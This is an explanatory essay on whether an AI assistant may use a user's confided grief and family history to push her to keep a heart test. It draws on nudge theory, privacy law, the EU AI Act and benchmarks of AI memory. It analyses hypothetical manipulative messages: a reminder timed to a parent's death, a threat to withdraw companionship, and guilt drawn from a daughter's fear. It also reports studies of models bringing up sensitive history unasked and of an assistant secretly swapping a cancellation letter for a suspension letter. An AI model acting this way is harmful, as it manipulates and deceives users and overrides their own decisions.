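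Even so, the assistant once made up a diagnostic statement despite instructions never to give a diagnosis. When some seriously ill patients became tearful, it said things like "I completely understand." Clinicians learn to say "I can only imagine" instead, because "I completely understand" implies that they have been through the same thing. Research staff stayed in the room throughout and a trained doctor was available for anyone who became distressed, but Maria would have neither.

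*AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (2025) describes SOPHIE, a program that plays a cancer patient so that clinicians can practise giving serious news. None of these three projects tested an AI that gives real patients bad news, so there is little direct evidence of how well one would do it.

Amelung and colleagues suggest that developers work less on apologies and condolences, which some people find offensive from a machine, and more on sensitive behaviour such as asking about a person's circumstances. The assistant's most useful line in the conversation above was its question about the worst part of waiting, which it could ask without claiming to feel anything.

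## Do the arguments for nudging cover the use of private history?

The timed message reminds Maria about her heart test on a morning when she is probably thinking about her father. It gives her no new information or argument, and leaves her to decide what to do. This makes it look like a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or altering their incentives much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In their best-known example, a school cafeteria puts healthy food where pupils will see it first.

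Thaler and Sunstein defend such nudges on four grounds. Someone has to decide where the food goes, so some influence is unavoidable. Pupils who want cake can still take it. The nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Finally, its designer should be willing to defend it openly, a condition Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls and call the publicity principle.

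### The case for nudging, applied to Maria

The point about unavoidable influence fits reminders quite well. A reminder has to arrive on some day, and one sent on a random date could land on the anniversary by chance. But the need to pick a day doesn't show that the assistant may look up when her father died and pick that one.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, object that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when people would have reasoned just as badly without the nudge. A defender of nudging could answer that nobody persuades by reasons alone, since a doctor's warm smile helps too. Hausman and Welch accept that but see a huge difference in aim. A doctor who happens to smile while explaining the test wants Maria to follow the explanation, whereas an assistant that waits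 for the anniversary offers no explanation and relies entirely on her mood.

The timed message does leave Maria's options open, because she can ignore it as easily as any other reminder. De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that whether an influence is hidden is at best weakly connected to how hard it is to resist. Thaler and Sunstein also want nudges to be "easy and cheap" to avoid, and some of the other messages don't meet that standard. Maria would lose the assistant's company if she refused the conditional message, and she would feel guilty if she refused the daughter message. The defence of nudging therefore doesn't cover these two messages, even though neither changes her economic incentives.

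It is harder to say whether Maria would be better off by her own judgement, because she currently thinks she should cancel. The assistant would have to appeal to what she would want if she were thinking more clearly. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that nobody can call a choice flawed without some standard of a correct one.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, separates several reasons why people might need a nudge, and two of them could apply to Maria. Some people have no objection to donating their organs but never register because they hate thinking about their own death. A nudge brings what they do into line with what they want. Other people correctly believe that they won't regret a choice most people regret, so a nudge pushes them away from what they want. If Maria is cancelling only because the test is horrible to think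 about, she resembles the people who never register. If she has long preferred not to know about an illness in advance, she may be one of those who won't regret their choice. The assistant can't tell which she is from the date of her father's death.

Hausman also observes that nudges correct flaws in people's thinking by using the same mental mechanisms that cause those flaws. This is fairly harmless in a cafeteria, where a pupil who grabs whatever is nearest now grabs an apple. But a reminder that reaches Maria when her dread is strongest could backfire by leading her to cancel that morning.

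### Does tailoring make a nudge better?

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, distinguishes ordinary nudges from "hypernudges", which software personalises and continually updates using data about the individual and other people. A speed bump is an ordinary nudge that slows every driver, including one in an ambulance. Google Maps provides hypernudges because it tracks where each driver goes and changes its suggestions when they ignore one. Yeung considers hypernudges far more powerful, partly because one company can apply them to millions of people at once.

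Once a pupil walks past the fruit, that nudge is over. But if Maria ignores the anniversary reminder, the assistant can record this and try again on her birthday, or on the evening after she describes a row with her daughter. She could easily resist each message, but the assistant could keep trying at different times until she gives in.

Tailoring is also defensible because a uniform nudge steers some people the wrong way. A reminder sent to every 52-year-old with an appointment would reach someone whose cardiologist has just said the test is unnecessary. Yeung grants that data-driven nudges can avoid this problem. Some supporters of nudging go further and hope that enough data will let planners target nudges that make people better off by their own standards. *The Nudge Wars* compares this hope with an older dispute among economists about whether socialist planners could know enough to run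 an economy. Maria's assistant has more data about her than any cafeteria manager has about a pupil, but it can't look up how much the dread bothers her.

The defence covers facts that help the assistant decide whether Maria needs the test, such as her father's heart disease, or make the test easier for her, such as her dislike of waiting for phone calls. The date of her father's death has no bearing on her heart or the clinic's arrangements, and only helps predict when she will be easier to persuade. An assistant that wanted to suit its reminders to her could use the date to leave her alone that day.

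### How well do nudges work?

In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That is larger than the average effects of fear appeals and motivational interviewing. But researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that adjust for unpublished failures. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

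| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Nudges about health | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The corrected data neither supported nor ruled out a small average effect for nudges as a whole. They gave moderate evidence of no average effect for assistance nudges and for health nudges. The timed message belongs to both groups.

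Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reached an even lower average of 0.01, but its model implies that the true effects vary enormously. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both reanalyses assume that effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which would mean that nearly half of all nudges push people the wrong way. The data would be equally consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot.

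The studies also vary greatly. The largest effect, 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more. The research blog Data Colada argues that averages of such different things are meaningless, with or without a correction. That seems right for Maria's purposes, since the effect of portion size on how much other people eat is no basis for predicting how she would respond to a reminder.

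*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, a reminder is more likely to help someone who has forgotten to confirm her test than someone like Maria, who has decided to cancel hers. The review also suggests, though nobody has tested this directly, that nudges suit one-time decisions better than habits people must keep up. That would favour a reminder about a single appointment.

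The best evidence on the typical effects of nudges comes from sets of trials that leave out no results. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes a comparison between published experiments and all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges in public services. The published nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' by 1.4.

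Dung argues that weak effects count morally against nudging, because they reduce its benefits without reducing many of the objections to it in proportion. A weaker influence might also be a smaller threat to people's autonomy, but a hidden nudge, for instance, is just as hidden when it fails to change what they do.

Suppose that sending reminders on the anniversary of a parent's death, rather than on an ordinary day, got 14 more people in every 1,000 to their tests. That figure is probably too high, because 1.4 points is the average effect of adding a whole nudge, and here only the date changes. The company would have used all 1,000 bereavements to get those 14 people there. It could reply that most of the others never noticed and that one of the 14 might have died without treatment. That is a serious reply, but it depends on users never finding out, and Reddit users were furious when they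 learned that researchers had searched their old posts for ways to persuade them.

These trials mostly tested fixed nudges that people had designed for large groups, so they are a poor guide to an AI that writes a new reminder for each user and adjusts it after every reply. Such reminders could be much more effective or just more annoying.

### Do nudges have to be hidden?

Bovens suspected that many nudges "work best in the dark". For example, people buying a new car will often add an expensive radio that they would never buy the next day. Once someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. If nudges generally work less well when people are aware of them, a designer must choose between being open and being effective.

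Experiments have mostly contradicted Bovens. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. On average, disclosure strengthened the effect on what people chose, but this advantage disappeared in the studies that also included a group with no nudge. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that people complied more with an online default when the disclosure was voluntary. They may do so because they take an openly explained default as a recommendation.

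Telling people about a nudge may also make them more willing to accept it. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about the nudge made them considerably more willing to accept a grocery basket that the shop had already filled with climate-friendly products.

A company can't assume that the same would happen with Maria. Defaults account for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues collected, and all but two of the experiments took place in a laboratory or online. An assistant that explains the timed message also reveals that it has been keeping track of her grief, whereas a shop that explains why it has filled a basket reveals only a fact about the basket.

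### Could the assistant announce the timed message?

Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal images, even when a government admits to using them, because nobody can monitor them. Bovens explains how these images differ from a cafeteria putting fruit at the front by distinguishing openness about a general method from openness about each use of it. If a government announced that it puts hidden pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one, whereas cafeteria customers can see where the fruit is. Bovens doesn't require a sign explaining the placement, as long as a watchful person could work out the reason and complain.

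The timed message fails this test. Maria may well notice the date, but she can't tell whether the assistant chose it on purpose. Other users can't help her the way other customers could, because each gets the reminder on a different day.

A general notice wouldn't solve the problem. Yeung imagines Facebook telling users that it designs its news feed to promote its commercial success, and argues that this would be too vague to excuse secretly steering their votes. A line in the settings about "choosing helpful times to contact you" would similarly fail to tell users that the assistant might use a parent's death to press them.

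Suppose the assistant is specific and says, "I am writing today because your father died on this date." Maria would probably ask what his death has to do with confirming an appointment this morning. If the true reason is that she seemed likely to find it harder to say no, the company would find it very hard to defend the message to her or to anyone else. "Today would be a good day" sounds as though the day suits Maria, but the assistant chose it to suit its own purpose. The publicity principle rules this out even if the announced message would still get her to the test, because it requires that the company be able to justify the method.

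Sometimes the company won't know the reason itself, because the software may have learned from users' replies that people confirm more appointments on certain dates. As with the stored cause of death, a developer could change the stored date and see whether the reminder's date changes too.

The assistant might also have had a kinder reason, such as thinking that Maria would find it meaningful to look after her heart on the anniversary. It could then have asked her on another day whether she would like a reminder on that date. Bovens sees little to object to when people set up nudges for themselves. If Maria had asked for the reminder, the assistant could send exactly the same words on the same morning.

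Without such a request, adding the explanation could make the message worse. Maria might barely notice a routine reminder, but she could hardly ignore one that begins by mentioning her father's death. The company should therefore apply the publicity test when it designs the system, and drop any method it couldn't defend publicly.

The test is much less useful against pressure that is already open. The father's-death message and the daughter message openly mention the memories they use. A company could defend the first message in public by saying that it reminds people how their parents died because this saves lives, and most users might approve. Bovens worried about the minority who don't want a government to nudge them, even if the majority voted for it. With private history, that minority would include many of the people with the most painful memories, and the assistant would have the most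 to use against them.

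## Did the person agree to this use of what they disclosed?

The assistant has Maria's painful memories only because she shared them. Suppose she told it about her father because she missed him and wanted comfort. She wasn't asking for medical advice, and she had no heart test to cancel yet. Months later, the assistant uses what she said to get her to a clinic. Whether she agreed to this depends on what people agree to when they confide in someone, which they rarely spell out.

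### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed an account of privacy called contextual integrity. On her view, people can share a secret without losing any privacy, as long as the information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where they shared it. A patient loses no privacy by describing an embarrassing symptom to a doctor, but the doctor would violate that privacy by telling the patient's employer.

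Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five elements: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition of transmission, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The table applies them to Maria.

| Element | When Maria confides | In the father's-death message |
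|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria and her father | Maria and her father |
| Sender | Maria | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company behind it | Maria |
| Type of information | A family loss that includes a medical fact | The same |
| Condition of transmission | She is talking for comfort | The assistant is trying to change her decision |

This case is unusual for the theory because the information returns to the person who shared it. In most privacy violations someone new learns something, as the employer does, but here nobody does, since Maria already knows how her father died. Someone could reasonably conclude that the message may be cruel but doesn't invade her privacy.

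The best reply is that the condition of transmission has changed. Suppose Maria cried about her father to a friend, who brought him up months later to win an argument about her health. She might well feel betrayed, even though the friend had told nobody, because she had confided on the understanding that it was safe to do so. Contextual integrity can account for that broken understanding. But much of what is wrong with the friend's behaviour is the attempt to hurt Maria into agreeing, which a theory about the movement of information doesn't fully explain.

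The answer also depends on which setting's norms apply. If the friend were a cardiologist, Maria would probably expect to hear that her father's illness raised her own risk, even if she had mentioned the illness over dinner. Nissenbaum accepts that a new use of information can break an established norm and still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. This gives some support to the family-history message but less to the father's-death message, because the assistant can convey the medical fact without retelling the death.

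The daughter message involves someone else's information. Maria's daughter told Maria she was afraid of losing her, and Maria passed this on. The daughter never agreed to let a company's software use her fear to make her mother feel guilty, and Maria can't agree for her.

### Who did Maria think she was talking to?

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, used Nissenbaum's theory to interpret interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. They found that people judged a disclosure differently depending on whether they saw the assistant or the company as the recipient. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant than a person about their disability, mostly because it needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. Three others thought mainly about the company and disclosed less. One of them worried about "people using your words against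 you".

Maria was probably thinking of the assistant that evening, since it answered her kindly. But the company decides what the assistant may later do with her story.

Taheri and colleagues argue that memory changes the terms on which a person shares information, because something said once, for one task, becomes available in every later conversation. Seven participants welcomed this because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But stored facts also turned up where they didn't belong. After one participant told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there.

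Two participants said they would accept a reminder of something they had disclosed if it was relevant. One of them also wanted the assistant to say where it got the information and why it was bringing it up. The timed message fails this second condition because the assistant hides its reason for choosing the date. The message about the father's death could meet both conditions if the assistant added that explanation, since his illness is relevant to Maria's heart. These conditions help determine whether the assistant should raise a subject, but they don't limit how hard it may then press.

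### Purpose limitation and health data

The EU's GDPR includes a principle similar to contextual integrity, called purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. Before using the data for a new purpose without consent or a specific legal basis, the organisation must consider factors such as how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect the person.

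A company would have a weak argument if it said that it stores memories to personalise replies and that all six messages are personalised replies. European regulators have long held that purposes such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. A clearer purpose, such as pointing out health risks, would cover the family-history message. The company would find it much harder to argue that this purpose covers picking the anniversary of a death from someone's calendar, which presumably holds the date so that she can remember it.

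The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to an assistant is the person's explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. So a company couldn't use this second exception to process Maria's data against her wishes, however dangerous it thought cancelling would be.

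The GDPR doesn't protect data about the dead, but its preamble counts disease risk as health data, so a note about Maria's father's heart disease is plausibly health data about her. The note about her daughter's fear is personal data about the daughter, who may never have used the assistant.

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. When Maria told the assistant about her father, she didn't explicitly consent to every later use of the story. Turning on a setting that lets the assistant remember health information would come closer to explicit consent, but it wouldn't cover using that information to frighten her.

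The person must also be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. This may be hard to guarantee. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) found in *FORGETMENOT* that five commercial assistants still revealed some personal information after it had been deleted, and did not show users everything they had stored.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. One would make it easier for AI developers to process personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests. Another would allow some sensitive data to remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. Neither change would mean that a person who talks to an assistant about their grief has consented to being emotionally pressured with it.

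The law can also permit something Maria would resent. She might tick a box allowing "health insights based on your memories", picture a reminder to take her vitamins, and then receive the message about her father's death. A court might find that she had consented, but she would be right to say this wasn't what she had in mind.

### Do assistants wait for a reason to bring up the past?

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models bring up sensitive history unasked. It paired 2,400 harmless requests with invented histories of earlier conversations, each containing one marked sensitive disclosure. A typical request asked for ideas for a quiet weekend. A model could answer every request well without the disclosure, and none involved an urgent danger.

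Four models answered each request with no history, with the full history, and with extracts selected by three memory systems. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much it used past information that the user had neither mentioned nor asked for. These scores measure severity, so an average of 70 doesn't mean 70% of the answers broke the rule. When two people scored a sample of 600 answers, about 92% of their scores were within 10 points of the model's.

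| Model | Score without memory | Scores with memory | Score with memory and an instruction to hold back | Rise in use of the disclosure when invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 8.9–26.6 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 51.3–72.0 | 0.3 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 57.4–83.0 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 69.7–82.2 | 0.1 | 27.0 |

In one case, a user asked for a quiet outing to clear her head. All four models suggested a spot by the water near her mother's old house, where she went to reflect on her mother's life. Some people would find this thoughtful, while others would prefer to have used a search engine.

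The scores stayed high even when memory systems filtered the history and passed on the marked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that other private details and summaries still reached the models.

A single sentence telling the models to hold back worked far better, cutting the scores to almost zero with the one memory system the researchers tried it on. In the main test, they had given the models no rule about using memories. So the models could hold back, but mostly didn't unless told to. A developer that leaves out such an instruction can't put all the blame on the model.

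The invitation in the last column of the table came from a separate experiment with 200 pairs of requests per model. The researchers gave the model only the sensitive disclosure and changed only whether the user asked it to use what they had shared earlier. Permission made all four models use the disclosure more, but their answers weren't measurably more helpful and went slightly further beyond what the request called for.

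HUSH-Bench applies the rule that sensitive history should enter a reply only when the user's current message gives a reason, for example by raising the subject again or asking the assistant to use what it knows. Xu and colleagues chose this as a conservative policy, and they accept that other cultures, or services that look after people, might want an assistant to bring up the past more readily. A high score therefore means that a model broke the rule, but not necessarily that users minded. The tests involved only ten fictional people and single replies in English.

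Maria arguably gives the assistant a reason to mention her father's heart disease when she says she wants to cancel a heart test, but she gives it no reason to retell his death. Models may not reliably keep to that distinction. In a smaller test, when users reopened a sensitive subject, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each went beyond what the message called for in at least 80% of 40 cases.

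A reader also can't tell from the timed message whether it follows the rule. HUSH-Bench measures only visible uses of history, so a reminder that never mentions the father would score zero.

### Leaks between parts of a person's life

Pulipaka and colleagues also used PersistBench to test whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. The median model failed in 53% of 200 cases, with failure rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. As in their sycophancy tests, the researchers had searched for difficult cases and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. The worst leaks were from memories of education and formative experiences into questions about health.

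One possible remedy is to sort memories under headings such as health, work and family. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven models. It reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average but hardly affected sycophancy. They note that sorting can fail when a memory belongs under more than one heading. The death of Maria's father, for example, belongs under both health and family. An assistant might miss the medical risk if it filed the death only under family, or treat her grief as a clinical fact if it filed it only under health.

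An assistant can also pass private history on to other people. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this. *Loose Lips* (2026) describes the benchmark as having ten invented users, with an average of 147 personal details each, and 49 tasks per user, such as negotiating with a landlord. Another AI model decided which details were appropriate to share in each task. *CIMemories* reports that leading models wrongly revealed up to 69% of details.

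Leaks also add up over time. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of details at least once after 48 tasks, while a version trained to respect context stayed below 5%. But training a model to be more helpful can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained this way might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

These are more typical violations of contextual integrity, because the information reaches someone new. This could happen to Maria if her assistant wrote to the clinic for her. The assistant might be right to mention her father's early heart disease, but the clinic doesn't need to know that she cried about him one evening.

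### Can someone consent in advance?

When Maria confided in the assistant, she couldn't have foreseen the heart test. Taheri and colleagues asked eight of their participants about a control that would let them choose, message by message, what an assistant remembered. Four turned it down. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant.

Maria might still be able to consent in advance to something more specific. If she knows she tends to cancel appointments when frightened, she could tell the assistant beforehand what to do when that happens. Psychiatry has a much stronger version of this, the self-binding directive.

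Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during mania they spend their savings and refuse treatment. While well, they can write a self-binding directive asking doctors to treat them at the first signs of an episode, even if they object at the time. People also call these Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008.

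The main ethical dispute is over why the earlier self should have authority over the later one. On a similar question about dementia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person formed while competent should prevail because they express that person's values about their life as a whole. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the patient in front of them, who may be content and no longer care about those values.

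The earlier self has a stronger claim in bipolar disorder than in dementia, because the person expects to recover and live with the consequences. They may also know from several past episodes how such episodes end. But an ill person can still have good reasons to object. A drug may have caused side effects they didn't anticipate, or their doctor may have mistaken ordinary anger for mania.

In a 2021 study by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 565 UK service users with bipolar disorder gave written answers to a question about self-binding directives. About 82% endorsed the directives and 11% rejected them. Among the supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. Objectors cited practical problems and human rights, and some thought that their wishes when unwell were valid too. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with the condition.

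The supporters' main reason doesn't apply to Maria. They want others to overrule them when illness has impaired their judgement, but she will probably still have decision-making capacity when she asks to cancel. An earlier request could therefore permit the assistant to argue with her, but not to stop her from cancelling.

### Do people benefit from binding themselves?

People with full capacity also use commitment contracts, in which they agree to lose something if they fail to do what they planned. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman describe a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. Smokers who opened one deposited their own money for six months and lost it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% of those offered an account accepted. But smokers who had received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to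 pass the test than those who hadn't, and a surprise test at 12 months gave a similar result.

Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with ordinary rewards in a US trial with 2,538 participants. About 14% of smokers accepted a programme that required a deposit, while 90% accepted one that only paid rewards. After six months, 10% of all smokers offered a deposit programme had quit, compared with 16% of those offered rewards and 6% of those who received usual care. Deposits seemed to work particularly well for the minority willing to make them.

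People can also choose commitments that hurt them. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John describes a savings contract in the Philippines that let people choose their own penalty for missing payments. The contract increased savings on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Maria might ask for pressure, expecting it to get her to the clinic, then find that it only makes her feel worse about cancelling.

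None of these trials tested emotional pressure. The smokers also knew how much they could lose, whereas someone who tells an assistant "push me" doesn't know which memory it will use.

### "Push me if I try to cancel"

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a milder arrangement than a binding contract. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their immediate approval. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would briefly explain its objections, citing the evidence or the user's own goals. The user could overrule it or switch modes at any time.

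This suits Maria better than a self-binding directive because her later decision always prevails. It also weakens the commitment, since she could turn off the coach when she was most frightened. But it could still help, much as an alarm clock across the room helps someone who could switch it off and go back to bed.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that letting users opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer their choices. A broad label is also a poor basis for consent, because someone might choose "coach" to get help exercising more without realising that this also lets the assistant bring up their dead parent.

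*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows what can go wrong when an assistant gives a user's past too much authority. In one experiment, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing a past decision to remove an employee with each of six models. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the position they had reached together. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied every time, so the history made some of them resist.

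The users hadn't asked those models to hold them to anything. Yang contrasts them with a programmer who had told an assistant not to write complete code for a project because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. His earlier instruction had covered exactly this request. But his delight doesn't show that every user in his position would want a refusal, and he could presumably have got the code elsewhere if he had needed it.

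In another experiment, 360 American adults played investors who had publicly supported a start-up and then decided to withdraw. They asked an assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Yang had written the assistant's replies in advance.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% |
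| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 60% | 0% |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead, without saying so | 12% | 75% |

People who received the substituted letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant was questioning their decision than people whose assistant had complied. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Yang can't tell whether they had noticed the change before sending it.

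Maria's assistant could do the same thing by drafting a message that asks the clinic to postpone the test when she had asked it to cancel. She might send the message without reading it closely. A general request to "push me" should not permit this, because she would believe she had cancelled the test when the clinic had only postponed it.

Asking for permission also affects what people do. Offering a view first reduced the number of cancellation letters about as much as openly resisting did. Some participants may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, and others may just have lost momentum. Yang advises asking only when the stakes are high enough. Cancelling a heart test probably qualifies, but an assistant that asked before every cancelled haircut would be very annoying.

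Of the 61 people offered the assistant's view, 37 chose to hear it. About 68% of them ended up preferring to suspend the investment, compared with 42% of those who declined. People who were already unsure may have been more willing to listen, so the difference doesn't show that the advice changed anyone's mind.

Maria's permission would be most useful if she named the decision it covers, the memory the assistant may use and when the assistant must stop. She might write: "If I try to cancel my heart test, remind me once about my family history and ask me why. If I still want to cancel, write the cancellation message." The assistant could then remind her of her family history without doubting whether she minded.

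She could go further and ask the assistant to remind her how her father died. That would remove much of the objection that it was misusing what she had confided, though she might not foresee how the reminder would feel when it came. Her request still wouldn't permit the assistant to exaggerate, for instance by telling her that she is doing what her father did.

She could even agree to the conditional message, risking the assistant's companionship as the smokers risked their savings. But the users most likely to respond to this threat are those who would be hurt most by losing that companionship, while the smokers could afford to lose their deposits.

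Permission can also go out of date. If Maria's cardiologist later tells her that she no longer needs the test, an assistant following her earlier instruction would argue against a sensible cancellation. It would learn about the cardiologist's advice if it first asked her why she wants to cancel.

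## What do the law and AI companies' rules say about manipulation that helps?

Few users will write an instruction as careful as Maria's. When they don't, the company decides how hard its assistant may press them, within the limits of the law. The most direct limit is in the EU's AI Act, which has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

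Article 5(1)(a) of the Act is a single long sentence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide it into four conditions. A company breaks the ban only if all four hold:

1. It places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
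3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read the law.

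Any company that offers an assistant in the EU meets the first condition. The second covers some techniques that people can perceive, as well as those they can't, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to see. The European Commission counts techniques as manipulative when they exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and the anniversary of a father's death is plainly one. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The timed message and the daughter message might therefore qualify even though Maria can see what the assistant is doing. The conditional message looks deceptive, since its threat is probably empty.

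Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards them. An assistant that started telling stories about dead parents because they raised attendance could meet the second condition without anyone planning it. The company would have a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken proper precautions against serious harm.

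The third condition is harder to meet, because a minor influence doesn't count. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, though they may consider one particular person when the manipulation is personalised. A single upsetting message probably wouldn't impair Maria's judgement enough, since she could still close the app and cancel, but a month of them might. The Commission's idea of an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour, and Maria lacks that understanding when she reads the timed message.

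### Where the ban stops

Suppose the message about the death of Maria's father meets the first three conditions, and she keeps her appointment because of it. That decision hasn't harmed her, so the fourth condition isn't met and the ban doesn't apply. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the AI Act bans process harm only when it comes with outcome harm.

The European Commission accepts this result. Its example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission doesn't think the chatbot is likely to cause significant harm, because the lasting health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting.

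Another of its examples is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise without rest or water. The company has broken the ban if it could have foreseen that someone would have a heart attack as a result and took no proper precautions, even if it only wanted people to be healthier. Good intentions therefore don't exempt a company that manipulates its users, but it may escape the ban if the results are good.

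Whether the ban applies therefore depends partly on how often the assistant is right. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened, and regulators may consider how many people a system affects. If an assistant presses 1,000 people and is wrong about 400 of them, a regulator could ask what happened to the 400. Most would have had an unnecessary medical appointment, which is hardly significant harm. The harm could be significant if the assistant had pressed them to have surgery or stop taking a medicine.

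Psychological harm counts too, and the European Commission notes that it can build up over time. But the harm must come from the distorted behaviour, and Maria's pain at reading about her father comes directly from the message. One bad evening would probably be too slight anyway, because regulators may give less weight to brief and reversible effects. The conditional message is more like the Commission's example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with possible consequences as serious as suicidal behaviour. One such message wouldn't make Maria dependent on the assistant, but regular threats to withdraw might have that effect on a lonelier user.

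The Commission also says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. An AI system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aim, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people judge for themselves. The message about family history easily meets this standard, and the message about the father's death could meet it too if it were reworded to be accurate.

### Medical treatment and vulnerable people

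*Recital 29* also protects medical treatment from the bans, including psychological therapy and physical rehabilitation, when it follows the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. This makes sense, because a therapist might use software to make a patient with a phobia face what frightens him. But Maria's assistant isn't treating her, and she hasn't agreed to a frightening technique. A company that relied on this passage would also have to meet medical standards, and the standard advice is to avoid excessive bluntness when breaking bad news.

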